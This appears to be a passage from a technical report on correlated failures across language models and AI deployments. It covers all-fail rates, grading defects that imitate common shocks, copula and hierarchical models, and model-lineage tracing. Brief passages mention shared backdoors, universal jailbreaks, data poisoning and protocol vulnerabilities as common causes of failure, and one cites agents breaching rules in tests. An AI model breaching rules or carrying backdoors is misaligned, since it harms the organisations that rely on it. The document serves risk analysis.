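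Shared errors also distort grading when developers use one model's answers as the answer key for another. Suppose the model supplying the key (the judge) is right on 80% of questions, the graded model is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. Then both are right on 55%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of their joint errors, their answers match on another 9% of questions, and the graded model scores 64%. If they agreed on only a third of their joint errors, it would score 60%, its true accuracy. Kim and colleagues found this inflation for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge's answer was wrong.

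In hiring, the effects were more mixed. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants were a poor fit, so not every exclusion was an error.

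A second simulation let firms make new offers until they had filled their jobs. Applicants now did best when every firm used the same model, because those who received offers had several to choose from. Firms did worst in that case. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies, because the benefit of those models' accuracy outweighed the harm from their correlation.

### Hard questions make unrelated models fail together

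All these chance baselines assume that every question is equally hard and every wrong option equally likely to be chosen. Kim and colleagues, including Nikhil Garg, acknowledged this limitation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) turned it into a general objection. "Monoculture" here means that models agree more than independent models would.

To see the problem, suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Every model misses 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and on any given question the models fail independently. Each model's overall failure rate is 30%, so multiplying would predict that two models both fail on 9% of questions. They actually both fail on

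½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.5² = 13%,

which gives r = (0.13 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.19. The models share no data, weights or ancestors, and the whole correlation comes from the questions. In general, if d is the chance that a model fails on a particular question, and is the same for both models, then

r = variance of d / (p(1 − p)).

Tempting wrong options similarly raise how often two models agree when both are wrong. Suppose each question has three wrong options, and a model that answers incorrectly chooses the tempting one 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. Two unrelated models would then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of their joint errors, almost exactly the HELM average. Real tests seem to contain such options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

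Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In their version, model j gets item i right with probability

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is (not the failure chance d above), and aᵢ is how strongly success depends on ability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method could also estimate which wrong options were tempting. They then subtracted the predictions from the results and checked whether the residuals were still correlated. On HELM the excess correlation nearly disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On HuggingFace it shrank but was still noticeable within groups of models with a common origin.

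This does not establish that the HELM models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model in the sample misses a question, the method classes it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share architectures and training data, they found almost no correlation. The correlation among these models appeared only when they added other companies' models, which gave different answers to some of the questions that OpenAI's models had all missed.

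Jo and colleagues also proved that a baseline with enough hidden variables can explain any pattern of joint failures as independent. An analyst's choice of baseline and models can therefore make excess correlation appear or disappear. The researchers recommend justifying the baseline with theory, using a varied set of models, and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

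### Shared difficulty is itself a common cause

The objection matters less for joint failure risk than it seems to. In the example, the two models fail together on 13% of questions, whatever the reason, so a hospital that used the second model to check the first would face a joint failure rate of 13%, not 9%. Difficulty is a hidden condition that raises every model's failure probability, like the variable Y in the one-factor Gaussian model.

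The remedy depends on why the models fail together. If they share an ancestor, replacing one of them with an unrelated model should help. If a question is hard for every available model, changing models achieves little, and the organisation has to send such cases to people, decline them or wait for better models.

People can help reduce shared errors because they find different things hard than models do. Software engineers have long used the Eckhardt–Lee model, in which programs by different developers fail together because some inputs are intrinsically difficult. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compared programs written by people and by language models. The models' programs tended to fail together, though less than the people's programs did, and the two groups often failed on different test cases. Pairing a model's program with a person's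 improved reliability by a factor of about 2 to 15, depending on the programming problem.

The cause of a correlation also determines whether it holds for other tasks. If a deployment handled only tasks like those in the hard half of the test, r would be zero, but both models would fail together on 25% of tasks. If it handled only tasks like those in the easy half, r would still be zero, but they would fail together on 1%. The test's r of 0.19 comes from mixing hard and easy questions, so it fits neither deployment. Joint failure rates for each level of difficulty would be more useful.

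Hard inputs matter less as a cause of shared errors when deployments do unrelated work. A hard referral at a hospital does not make a bank's payments harder to screen, but a flaw in a base model they share could affect both. In a benchmark, every model answers the same questions, so benchmarks probably overstate how much difficulty contributes to shared errors in unrelated deployments.

### Whether a second provider helps

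Studies consistently find that models from different providers share many errors, but their results conflict on whether models from the same provider share more. Buying from two providers would remove much of the correlation if shared errors came mainly from lineage.

Kim and colleagues found a small provider effect on both leaderboards. Chen did too. Correlations were 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Ross and colleagues found no significant difference in their trading scenarios. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found none among 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two of those models' errors was about 0.65, even after adjustments for extreme values.

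In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. Three leading judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Among six frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Between a frontier judge and a small open model, it was only 0.07.

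That last figure is a clue to why the studies disagree. Models of similar ability tend to miss the same questions, and the leading companies' models are similar in ability. Sharing a provider matters more where it indicates common lineage, as on HuggingFace. Small samples also contribute to the disagreement, since the three Gemini judges form only three pairs.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and on their main dataset the correlation between frontier judges barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is a weak answer to Jo and colleagues, because the adjustment measured difficulty by the errors of the small open models. Those errors had little in common with the frontier judges' errors, so adjusting for them could not have removed much of the correlation.

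A second provider therefore probably gives some protection, but far less than independence would. If two models each fail on 10% of tasks, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces double failures from 5.5% to 4.6%, while independence would reduce them to 1%.

A much weaker second model lowers the correlation further, but it also makes more errors. Hossain and colleagues estimated how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to with n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Adding five small models to the six frontier judges raised this estimate from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that a three-judge panel of GPT, Claude and Grok achieved.

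*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that changing the model altered the pattern of failures more than changing the prompt or the programming language. Some pairs of models shared far fewer failures than others, but programs from different models still often failed on the same inputs, especially unusual ones. Buyers would do better to test particular pairs on their own tasks than to choose them by company name.

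Comparing models' ordinary writing may help in choosing which pairs to test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a compression program to measure how many patterns each pair's texts shared. They also compared the pairs' wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Excess agreement was 0.086 for pairs with the least similar texts, about half the 0.167 for pairs with the most similar texts. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference.

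Their baseline accounted for tempting wrong options, but it used each model's overall error rate, so it did not remove the effect of hard questions. They also did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

### From test questions to severe failures

Before using these numbers outside the test, an analyst has to check that the shared errors are real. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found six science questions out of 198 on which four models from different families all gave the same answer and the grading program marked it wrong. In two of the six, the answer was correct but in an unexpected format. The test format can also create patterns in the errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, across 24 models, the largest shared pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this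 pattern depended on one small model.

Forecasting errors can be correlated even when forecasters work independently, because every forecast is compared with the same outcome. For example, two people who independently give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads have perfectly correlated errors. This makes it harder to interpret the average correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The résumé study has a similar weakness, because a mistake in the human rating affects both models' errors.

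Models also make the same mistakes on more realistic tasks. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven frontier multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on unusual cases from real patients. On average, two models both passed or both failed 74.4% of the cases, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, and no model expressed doubt about any case it failed. These failures would be serious in a clinic, but the cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the rates do not apply to ordinary patients.

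The measured correlation also depends on what counts as a failure. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared product recommendations from two providers' models and found that the models tended to leave out the same brands but recommend different ones. An analyst would find a strong correlation by counting omissions as failures, but might find almost none by counting bad recommendations.

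The r measured on common errors also may not hold for rare failures, because failures under a Gaussian copula with a fixed latent correlation ρ become less dependent as they become rarer. Suppose two models each fail on 30% of test questions with an r of 0.32, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.5. If each model has a 0.1% chance of a severe failure, the chance that the second fails when the first does is about 32% if r stays the same, but only about 5% if ρ stays the same.

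A low correlation between two models' errors on a test is weak evidence that their severe failures are independent, because the models could disagree on thousands of ordinary questions and still contain the same backdoor.

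## Measuring how often every model fails on the same task

The direct way to measure how often all the models in a pool fail together is to give them the same questions and calculate the share that every model gets wrong, called the all-fail rate. Correlations between pairs of models cannot determine this rate. Chen measured it in June 2026 with 67 models from 21 providers. Chen writes it as β, a symbol that engineers use for a different quantity, the common-cause fraction.

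*When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) initially reported an all-fail rate of 5.2% on a set of maths problems, more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. In September, Chen corrected the rate to zero because an audit had traced every failure to an evaluation error, according to the study's updated web page. Both figures concern wrong benchmark answers, not severe failures. The original analysis is still worth following because faulty questions can look exactly like a common shock.

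### A limit on any system that picks an answer

An organisation that uses several models needs a rule for choosing among their answers. It might send each question to the model most likely to get it right, take a vote, or try a cheap model first and pass doubtful cases to a stronger one. Each of these rules returns an answer that one of the models gave. If all the models are wrong, the system is wrong too, so

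highest possible accuracy = 1 − all-fail rate.

Only a perfect selector, which finds a correct answer whenever any model has given one, would reach this limit. Its advantage over the best single model would be

largest possible gain = best model's failure rate − all-fail rate.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, and at least one was right on the other 98.4%. The best model was right on 90.5%, so a system that always picked a correct answer when any model gave one would have gained 7.9 percentage points. A majority vote of all 15 often missed correct answers that some models gave, and it scored only 84.3%, about six points below the best model alone.

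The limit does not apply to a system that can produce a new answer. The average of several wrong estimates may be right, and a model that reads the others' attempts may find an answer that none of them gave.

### Seventeen questions that 67 models missed

Chen reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The pool ranged from the leading models of the time to some of the cheapest. All 67 models answered 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and a program graded the answers. It marked all the models wrong on the same 17 problems.

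A one-factor Gaussian model with the pool's average latent correlation, 0.78, predicted an all-fail rate of 2.1%, or about seven problems. A Gaussian copula with a separate latent correlation for each of the 2,211 model pairs predicted 2.3%, only slightly closer to the observed rate. The apparent excess over these predictions was therefore about ten problems.

Chen then repeated the comparison on random subsets of the pool. With two models there was no gap, because Chen had fitted the prediction to pairs. The gap widened as the subsets grew, and with all 67 models the recorded rate was 2.5 times the one-factor prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). A common shock would produce this pattern, because it stops the all-fail rate from falling towards zero as the pool grows.

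Two other sets of problems seemed to confirm the result. All 67 models failed on 13 of 298 harder maths problems. In competitive programming, 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 problems, about three times the one-factor prediction. In June, this looked like direct evidence that language models share blind spots that pairwise correlations understate.

### Using the wrong correlation

An earlier version of Chen's analysis used r in place of ρ. The average r was 0.53, and entering it as ρ lowered the predicted all-fail rate on MATH-500 from 2.1% to 0.16%, which raised the gap from 2.5 times to 32. On the programming problems, the same mistake would have raised the gap from 3.1 times to 17.

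Suppose ten AI models each miss 30% of the questions, and their errors follow the one-factor model exactly, with ρ = 0.5. All ten then fail on 2.3% of the questions, and the failure correlation between any two of them is 0.32. An analyst who mistakenly enters 0.32 as ρ will predict an all-fail rate of 0.6% and wrongly report that joint failures are almost four times as common as the one-factor model predicts.

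Analysts can catch this mistake by checking the formula's prediction for two models. In the example, each pair of models fails together on 15.7% of the questions. The formula reproduces that figure when ρ is 0.5, but gives 13.1% when ρ is 0.32. If the formula does not reproduce the joint failure rate for pairs, it has the wrong correlation, and its predictions for larger groups are unreliable.

### How faulty questions imitate a common shock

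Of the 17 MATH-500 problems that every model seemed to miss, 16 had grading defects. Their reference answers took forms such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which the grading program could not match to any response. The other problem involved an answer that had been cut short. The audit removed nearly all the other all-fail events too:

| Test | Questions all models missed, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
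| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| Harder maths problems | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, a test of many subjects | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Even the one remaining failure is doubtful, because raters who checked the MMLU-Pro question found it ambiguous.

Grading errors also affected many questions besides the all-fail ones. The top score on MATH-500 rose from 83.6% to 98.8%, a difference of about 50 problems, and at most 17 of those were problems that every model had seemed to miss. Grading errors shared by many models also raise the correlations between pairs, so the June value of 0.78 for ρ is unreliable.

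To see why bad grading looks like a common shock, suppose a share g of the questions is faulty, so that every model is marked wrong on them. On the rest, each of m models fails independently with probability a. Then

recorded all-fail rate = g + (1 − g)aᵐ.

This is the common-shock formula with g in place of π. No statistical test on the table of right and wrong marks can distinguish the two, however many models the table includes, so someone has to read the questions to tell them apart.

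Adding models makes the problem worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 10 are faulty, and each model independently misses 10% of the others:

| Models in the pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions that all miss | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sound questions that all miss | 99 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Share of all-fail questions that are faulty | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

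A 1% rate of faulty questions barely affects a single model's measured accuracy, but if models erred independently, those questions would make up almost all of the all-fail count in a large pool. Real errors are correlated, so the number of sound questions in the count would fall more slowly as the pool grows, but it would still fall. This explains why Chen's gap grew with the size of the pool.

To guard against grading errors in the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the grader. But some problems accept several correct outputs, and a published solution can pass even if the grader rejects every other correct output. When Chen used special checkers for these problems, there was no problem that every model failed.

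Other benchmarks seem to have similar defects. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. The paper prints three of them in full. One refers to a figure that the dataset does not contain, another has two answer options that break off partway, and the third has a garbled option marked as correct. On all three, the models agreed with each other but not with the answer key. The paper treats this pattern as a sign of a possible defect, but no clinician has reviewed the questions.

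When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a good reason to check the question, but the key may still be right. Models that share a misconception would also agree. In the Colombian law test, models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option. An analyst who deleted every question on which the models agreed against the key would delete real shared failures along with the faulty questions.

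A better audit sorts the failures by cause. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) uses three categories: the model gave a wrong answer, the grader rejected a correct one, or the question or its reference solution was defective. Only the first counts as a model error. Grader errors arose mainly when a rule-based program failed to recognise a correct answer written in an equivalent mathematical form. Checking an all-fail rate this way takes little work, because experts need to read only the questions that every model missed, of which there were 17 in Chen's main test.

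The way researchers run a test can also create shared errors. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. None appeared when one model answered the same questions repeatedly with fresh randomness each time, but they did appear when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Across 24 models, Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in every order. Little shared structure remained beyond the models' overall skill, and Ali traced what did remain to one small model and two pairs of near-duplicates. This fits Chen's corrected result, though Ali used a different method and did not measure an all-fail rate.

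### The effect of the answer format and the pool

Chen's June analysis also concluded that the answer format determines whether models fail together. When 18 models answered 79 graduate-level science questions with the options removed, all 18 failed on 10 of them (12.7%). When the same questions were multiple-choice, the share that every model failed was close to zero.

Most of those ten questions could not be answered without their options. For example, a question that asks which of four listed compounds is the most acidic has no answer once the list is removed. Five AI judges had graded the free responses and largely agreed, but their agreement showed only that they applied the reference answers consistently, not that the questions made sense.

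For the corrected test, Chen screened out questions that depended on their answer options, which left 54. Chen found no question that every model failed in either format. The free-response result depends on the grading rule, however. When an answer counted as correct only if all five judges accepted it, there were four questions that every model failed.

Guessing should nevertheless lower all-fail rates on multiple-choice tests. If all 67 models guess independently and at random on a question with four options, the chance that they all miss it is 0.75⁶⁷, or about 1 in 230 million. One correct guess removes a question from the count, so the all-fail rate can be zero even on a subject where every model is only guessing.

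The all-fail rate also depends on the size of the pool, because adding a model can lower the rate but never raise it. If 66 of the 67 models fail on a question, the question does not count, even though an organisation that uses three of those 66 would have no correct answer to choose from. Someone assessing a particular system should therefore count the questions that every model in that system misses. A regulator concerned about widespread failure would learn more from the full distribution, including how often 30, 50 or 60 of the models fail on the same question, than from the all-fail rate.

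The corrected counts also come from too few questions to rule out rare shared failures. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set of tasks, seeing no all-fail events in 330 questions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.9%. For the 54 science questions, the upper limit is 5.4%. A system that handles a million tasks a year could therefore have thousands of complete failures that these tests were too small to detect.

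The method leaves out some failures that would matter in use. When a model reached its length limit before finishing its answer, Chen asked again with a higher limit or corrected for the missing answer. This makes sense in a test of what models can do. In a live service, however, a length limit that cuts off every model's answer is a shared cause of failure, and the user gets no answer.

Chen carried out both the original study and the audit, and no independent team has yet confirmed the zero. But the models' graded answers and the analysis code are public, so others can check it. The correction also went against Chen's own main result, which makes it more credible than if it had supported that result.

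### A Gaussian copula that seemed to fit

Four months before Chen's study, Turkmen and colleagues reported that a Gaussian copula describes shared errors well. They asked 12 or 13 models per dataset to judge true-or-false statements made from medical exam and general knowledge questions, and to label film reviews as positive or negative. They avoided the calibration mistake by fitting a latent correlation to every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.55 on the medical statements, 0.60 on general knowledge and 0.90 on the film reviews.

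The researchers then simulated errors from the fitted copula and counted how many models were wrong at once. On all three datasets, the simulated counts closely matched the real ones. This is a harder test than matching the pairs, which the method does automatically. But they fitted and tested the copula on the same data and judged the match from bar charts, where a doubling in the frequency of a very rare event would be hard to see. The result is good evidence about how often three or six models fail together, but weaker evidence about all twelve.

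Pairwise correlations are better suited to predicting the errors of a majority vote, which depend on whether half the models fail. In the one-factor model, the error rate of a very large pool's majority is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

The twelve models missed 25.4% of the medical statements on average. With ρ at 0.55, the formula predicts that a majority vote would be wrong on 18.6% of them, and the actual vote was wrong on 18.9%. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes equally accurate models and these models' accuracy ranged from 66% to 83%.

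The study mainly aimed to choose small groups of models, but its selection method does not rely on the copula. The method starts with the model whose answers are most informative about the correct answer, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information. The researchers estimated this information by counting answer patterns in 80% of the data and measured errors on the rest. On the medical statements, the five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and 17.1% for the best single model. Using all twelve raised the error rate to 18.8%. Twelve yes-or-no answers can form 4,096 patterns, and many were too rare to estimate which answer they indicated.

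In June, the two studies seemed to contradict each other, because Chen found more all-fail events than the copula predicted, while Turkmen and colleagues had found that the copula fit well. The audit removed that excess, which had been the evidence from real models against the copula's tail. The tail could still be wrong, because a test with no genuine all-fail events cannot distinguish a very low predicted rate from a slightly higher one.

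The remaining disagreement is about method. Turkmen and colleagues take the close fit as a reason to model shared errors with a Gaussian copula. Chen would directly count the tasks that every model fails, and the mathematical argument for doing so still holds after the correction. Counting is the better choice when an organisation can run its models on a few hundred representative tasks and check the ones they all miss, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

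## A hierarchical model of failures across deployments

Counting joint failures works when an organisation can give all its models the same tasks, but not for severe failures across a hundred organisations, because their deployments do different jobs and rarely fail. In that case, an analyst has to estimate the chance of many failures from what the deployments have in common, such as a base model or a test they all passed.

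Election forecasters' hierarchical models are a natural starting point, because they estimate shared errors in many places at once. No published model appears to do the same for AI deployments, so the one below combines parts that researchers have published separately for elections, AI evaluations, bank loans and engineering. Nobody has tested the combination. The two kinds of forecast match up as follows:

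| Election forecast | Failure model |
|---|---|
| State | Deployment |
| Poll | Evaluation result |
| Pollster's usual lean | Evaluator's usual lean, caused by its grading rule, prompts or tools |
| Demographic groups that states have in common | Lineages and data sources that deployments have in common |
| National polling error | Error shared by all evaluations |

### The equations

For deployment i in period t, with failure probability pᵢₜ,

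log(pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)) = μ + B + D + E + S + T + uᵢ.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of failure, the same transformation that forecasters apply to vote shares. The baseline μ is common to all deployments. B is the effect of the deployment's base model, D of its data source (which several base models may share), E of the evaluation suite it passed before approval, S of its sector and T of the period. The last term, uᵢ, covers anything specific to the deployment, such as its instructions or supervising staff.

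Suppose the baseline log-odds of failure are −4.9, and a hospital's deployment has effects of +0.4 for its base model, +0.1 for its data, +0.2 for its evaluation suite, −0.3 for its sector and +0.1 for the deployment itself. In an average period its log-odds are −4.4, a failure probability of 1.2%. If a new kind of attack then adds 1.5 to every deployment's log-odds, the hospital's probability rises to 5.2%. The other deployments' risks rise in a similar proportion, so the expected number of failures roughly quadruples.

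Equations of this form are standard in neighbouring fields. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses one to model right and wrong answers in AI evaluations, and suggests model families as one source of variation. *Bayesian inference for generalized linear mixed models of portfolio credit risk* (McNeil and Wendin, 2007) applies the same class of model to loans that may default together.

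Evaluation results enter through a second equation:

log-odds of failing a test task = log-odds of failing a real task + h + c

Here, h is the bias of one evaluator and c is the bias that all evaluations share. An analyst can estimate differences in h by comparing evaluators that test the same system. Heidemanns and colleagues similarly compared pollsters that adjusted for their respondents' party with pollsters that didn't. But the analyst can't estimate c by comparing evaluators, just as forecasters couldn't separate true opinion from a shared polling error using state polls alone.

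Gaps in tests make systems look safer than they are, so a sensible prior for c (the values an analyst considers plausible before seeing the data) would lie mostly below zero. If c were −1, a system that failed 1% of test tasks would fail about 2.7% of real ones.

### Crossed groups

Each deployment belongs to several groups at once, such as its sector and its base model. Statisticians call these groups crossed, because a bank and a hospital may use the same base model while two banks use different ones. The hierarchical model can estimate a separate effect for each kind of group, but only if the groups overlap enough. If every bank used base model A and every hospital used base model B, a higher failure rate among banks could come from either the sector or the base model. Including a few hospitals that use base model A would help to separate the two effects.

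The sizes of the effects determine how strongly any two deployments depend on each other:

ρ = variance of the effects they share / (variance of all effects + 3.29)

The 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution, which represents the luck that remains once a deployment's failure probability is fixed. Suppose the variances are 0.5 for base models, 0.3 each for data, evaluation suites and periods, 0.2 for sectors and 0.4 for private effects. These invented values give the following latent correlations:

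| What two deployments share | ρ |
|---|---|
| Period only | 0.06 |
| Period and sector | 0.09 |
| Period and data source | 0.11 |
| Period, data source and base model | 0.21 |
| Period, data source, base model and evaluation suite | 0.26 |

These figures apply while the effects are unknown. If long records show that one base model is worse than the rest, its effect becomes part of each user's ordinary failure probability and no longer comes as a surprise. An effect that changes from month to month can't be learned in advance this way. An analyst who cares about failures in the same month should therefore let the base-model effect vary over time, especially after updates.

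Experiments support including both a base-model effect and effects that reach beyond it. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two copies of one model, with the first handing its work to the second, the odds that one failed were about 784 times higher if the other had failed. For agents from different vendors that worked in parallel and never saw each other's output, the odds were still about 18.5 times higher. Contagion can't explain the second result, but much of it may come from the shared mission. The failures in these tests were rule breaches, so they are weak evidence of how large either effect is for severe failures.

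Benchmark results can be used to estimate some of the variances for ordinary errors. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of a statistical guide from the US standards agency, describes a related statistical model fitted to the results of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. The statistical model separates variance between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on both a task about small tables and a task about logical fallacies. On the table task, their performance varied more between questions but was more consistent on any single question. Two copies of an AI model that receive the same question should therefore fail together more often on the table task, even though the average scores are about the same.

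### Partial pooling for new base models

Many groups will have little data, particularly those for new base models. Suppose base models' effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the average, and an average model fails 1% of test tasks. A new model fails 3 tasks out of 100. Taking that result at face value gives 3%, while ignoring it gives 1%. Partial pooling gives a weighted average on the log-odds scale, where the weight on the model's own result is

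w = 0.5² / (0.5² + standard error²).

With 3 failures in 100 tasks, the standard error is about 0.59, so w is 0.42 and the estimate is 1.6%. With 30 failures in 1,000 tasks, w rises to 0.88 and the estimate to 2.6%.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and warn that methods that ignore the groups tend to produce overconfident conclusions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared four methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks. The hierarchical model gave the most stable results on the agent benchmark. Its estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a method that resampled whole groups. Both works concern benchmark performance. If the model were applied to severe failures instead, most groups would have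 none, and partial pooling would give those groups nearly the same estimate.

### Heavy tails and common shocks

The weights above assume that base models' effects follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of an effect of at least +2.5, enough to raise a 1% failure rate to 11%, is about 1 in 3.5 million. Under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale, the chance is about 1 in 270. With the heavier tail, partial pooling also pulls an unusually bad model less strongly towards the average once there is good evidence that it is bad. The t distribution is the safer choice because developers keep changing how they train models.

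It still doesn't account well for total failures. For 95% of a base model's users to fail, the effect would have to be about +7.5, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 18,000 under this t distribution. That figure follows from the shape of the curve, not from anything known about faulty updates or attacks. A separate common shock lets the analyst estimate such events directly:

- if a global shock occurs, every deployment fails
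- if a shock to one base model occurs, every deployment on that model fails
- otherwise, each deployment fails with probability pᵢₜ.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, gives candidates for the global shock. They include attacks that corrupt training data across all developers, universal jailbreaks (instructions that get past any model's safeguards) and vulnerabilities in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The case for a shock rests on known mechanisms such as these, because benchmarks provide little support for it. An audit removed the apparent excess of all-fail questions that Chen had reported.

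### Simulating the number of failures

Fitting the model produces thousands of plausible sets of values for its parameters, not a single best set. The analyst turns them into a distribution of failure counts by simulation:

1. Pick one plausible set at random, including the baseline, the group effects and the shock probabilities.
2. Draw a new period effect, and effects for any base models too new to have data.
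3. Draw whether the global shock occurs, and whether each base model has a shock of its own.
4. Calculate every deployment's failure probability, and draw whether it fails.
5. Count the failures, then return to the first step.

The chance of ten or more failures is the share of runs with at least ten.

Every deployment in a run must use the same set of parameters, because an analyst's uncertainty about the baseline acts like a common cause. Suppose 100 otherwise independent deployments share a failure probability that the analyst considers equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. Using the average of 1% gives a 0.34% chance of five or more failures. Drawing one of the two values for each run and applying it to all 100 deployments gives about 1.7%, five times as much.

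Estimating the tail also takes many more simulation runs than forecasting the winner of an election. An event with a 0.02% chance would occur about twice in 10,000 runs, which is too few for a useful estimate. In a million runs it would occur about 200 times, giving a relative standard error of around 7%.

The simulated average should match the intended failure rate. A baseline of −4.6 alone corresponds to a 1% failure rate, but if the effects have a total variance of 2, as in the table of correlations, the average is about 2.4%. The average is higher because positive effects raise a small probability more than negative effects lower it, so the analyst has to lower the baseline.

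### One hundred deployments on four base models

Take 100 deployments that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year. The global shock has a probability of 0.02%, and each base model has a 0.08% chance of a shock that makes all its users fail. To isolate the effect of the shocks, set all the group effects to zero. The chance of failing without a shock is then a, where

1 − 0.01 = (1 − 0.0002)(1 − 0.0008)(1 − a),

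which gives a = 0.90%. The first column below puts all the deployments on one base model. The second splits them 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four, and the third splits them equally.

| In one year | One base model | Split 40, 30, 20, 10 | Split 25, 25, 25, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more fail | 0.10% | 0.34% | 0.34% |
| 40 or more fail | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 90 or more fail | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
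| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one base model, a global shock or a shock to that model makes all 100 deployments fail, so the chances of at least 10, 40 and 90 failures are all 0.02% + 0.08% = 0.1%. With four base models, a shock to any of them causes at least ten failures, so the chance of ten or more is about 0.02% + 4 × 0.08% = 0.34%. Only the global shock and a shock to the largest model are likely to cause 40 or more failures, and only the global shock is likely to cause 90 or more.

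Diversity therefore makes medium-sized events more likely and the largest ones less likely. A response team that can handle nine failures at once would be overwhelmed more than three times as often with four base models as with one. A government worried about nearly every system failing together would face a fifth of the risk with four models. The figure for 40 or more failures depends on the largest model having exactly 40 users. With the same split, the chance of 45 or more is about 0.02%, compared with 0.10% for a single base model.

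The average correlation would be a poor guide to these changes. The failure correlation is 0.099 for two deployments on the same model and 0.020 for two on different models. Moving from one model to the uneven split lowers the average over all pairs from 0.099 to 0.043 but more than triples the chance of ten or more failures.

### Inferring hidden lineages

The example assumes that the analyst knows which deployments share a base model. Suppliers don't always disclose this, and the supplier's name is an unreliable substitute. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, one provider may have several model families that fail in different ways. Models from different companies can also behave alike, as they did in Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios.

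Shared wrong answers are better evidence of a common origin than shared right ones, because unrelated models often give the same right answer but are less likely to give the same unusual wrong one. *ErrorTrace* uses distinctive error patterns to trace models to their families. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) develop a test that needs only 40 multiple-choice questions, chosen from a pool of 3,000. They choose questions on which the original model clearly prefers the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options. An unrelated model must also tend to answer these questions differently. They then count how often the suspect model gives the original's answers.

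In one illustration, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B matched the original on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the fine-tuned version matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. Across 770 pairs of public models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. It also worked when the researchers changed a model's instructions or gave it documents to consult, as a company deploying it might.

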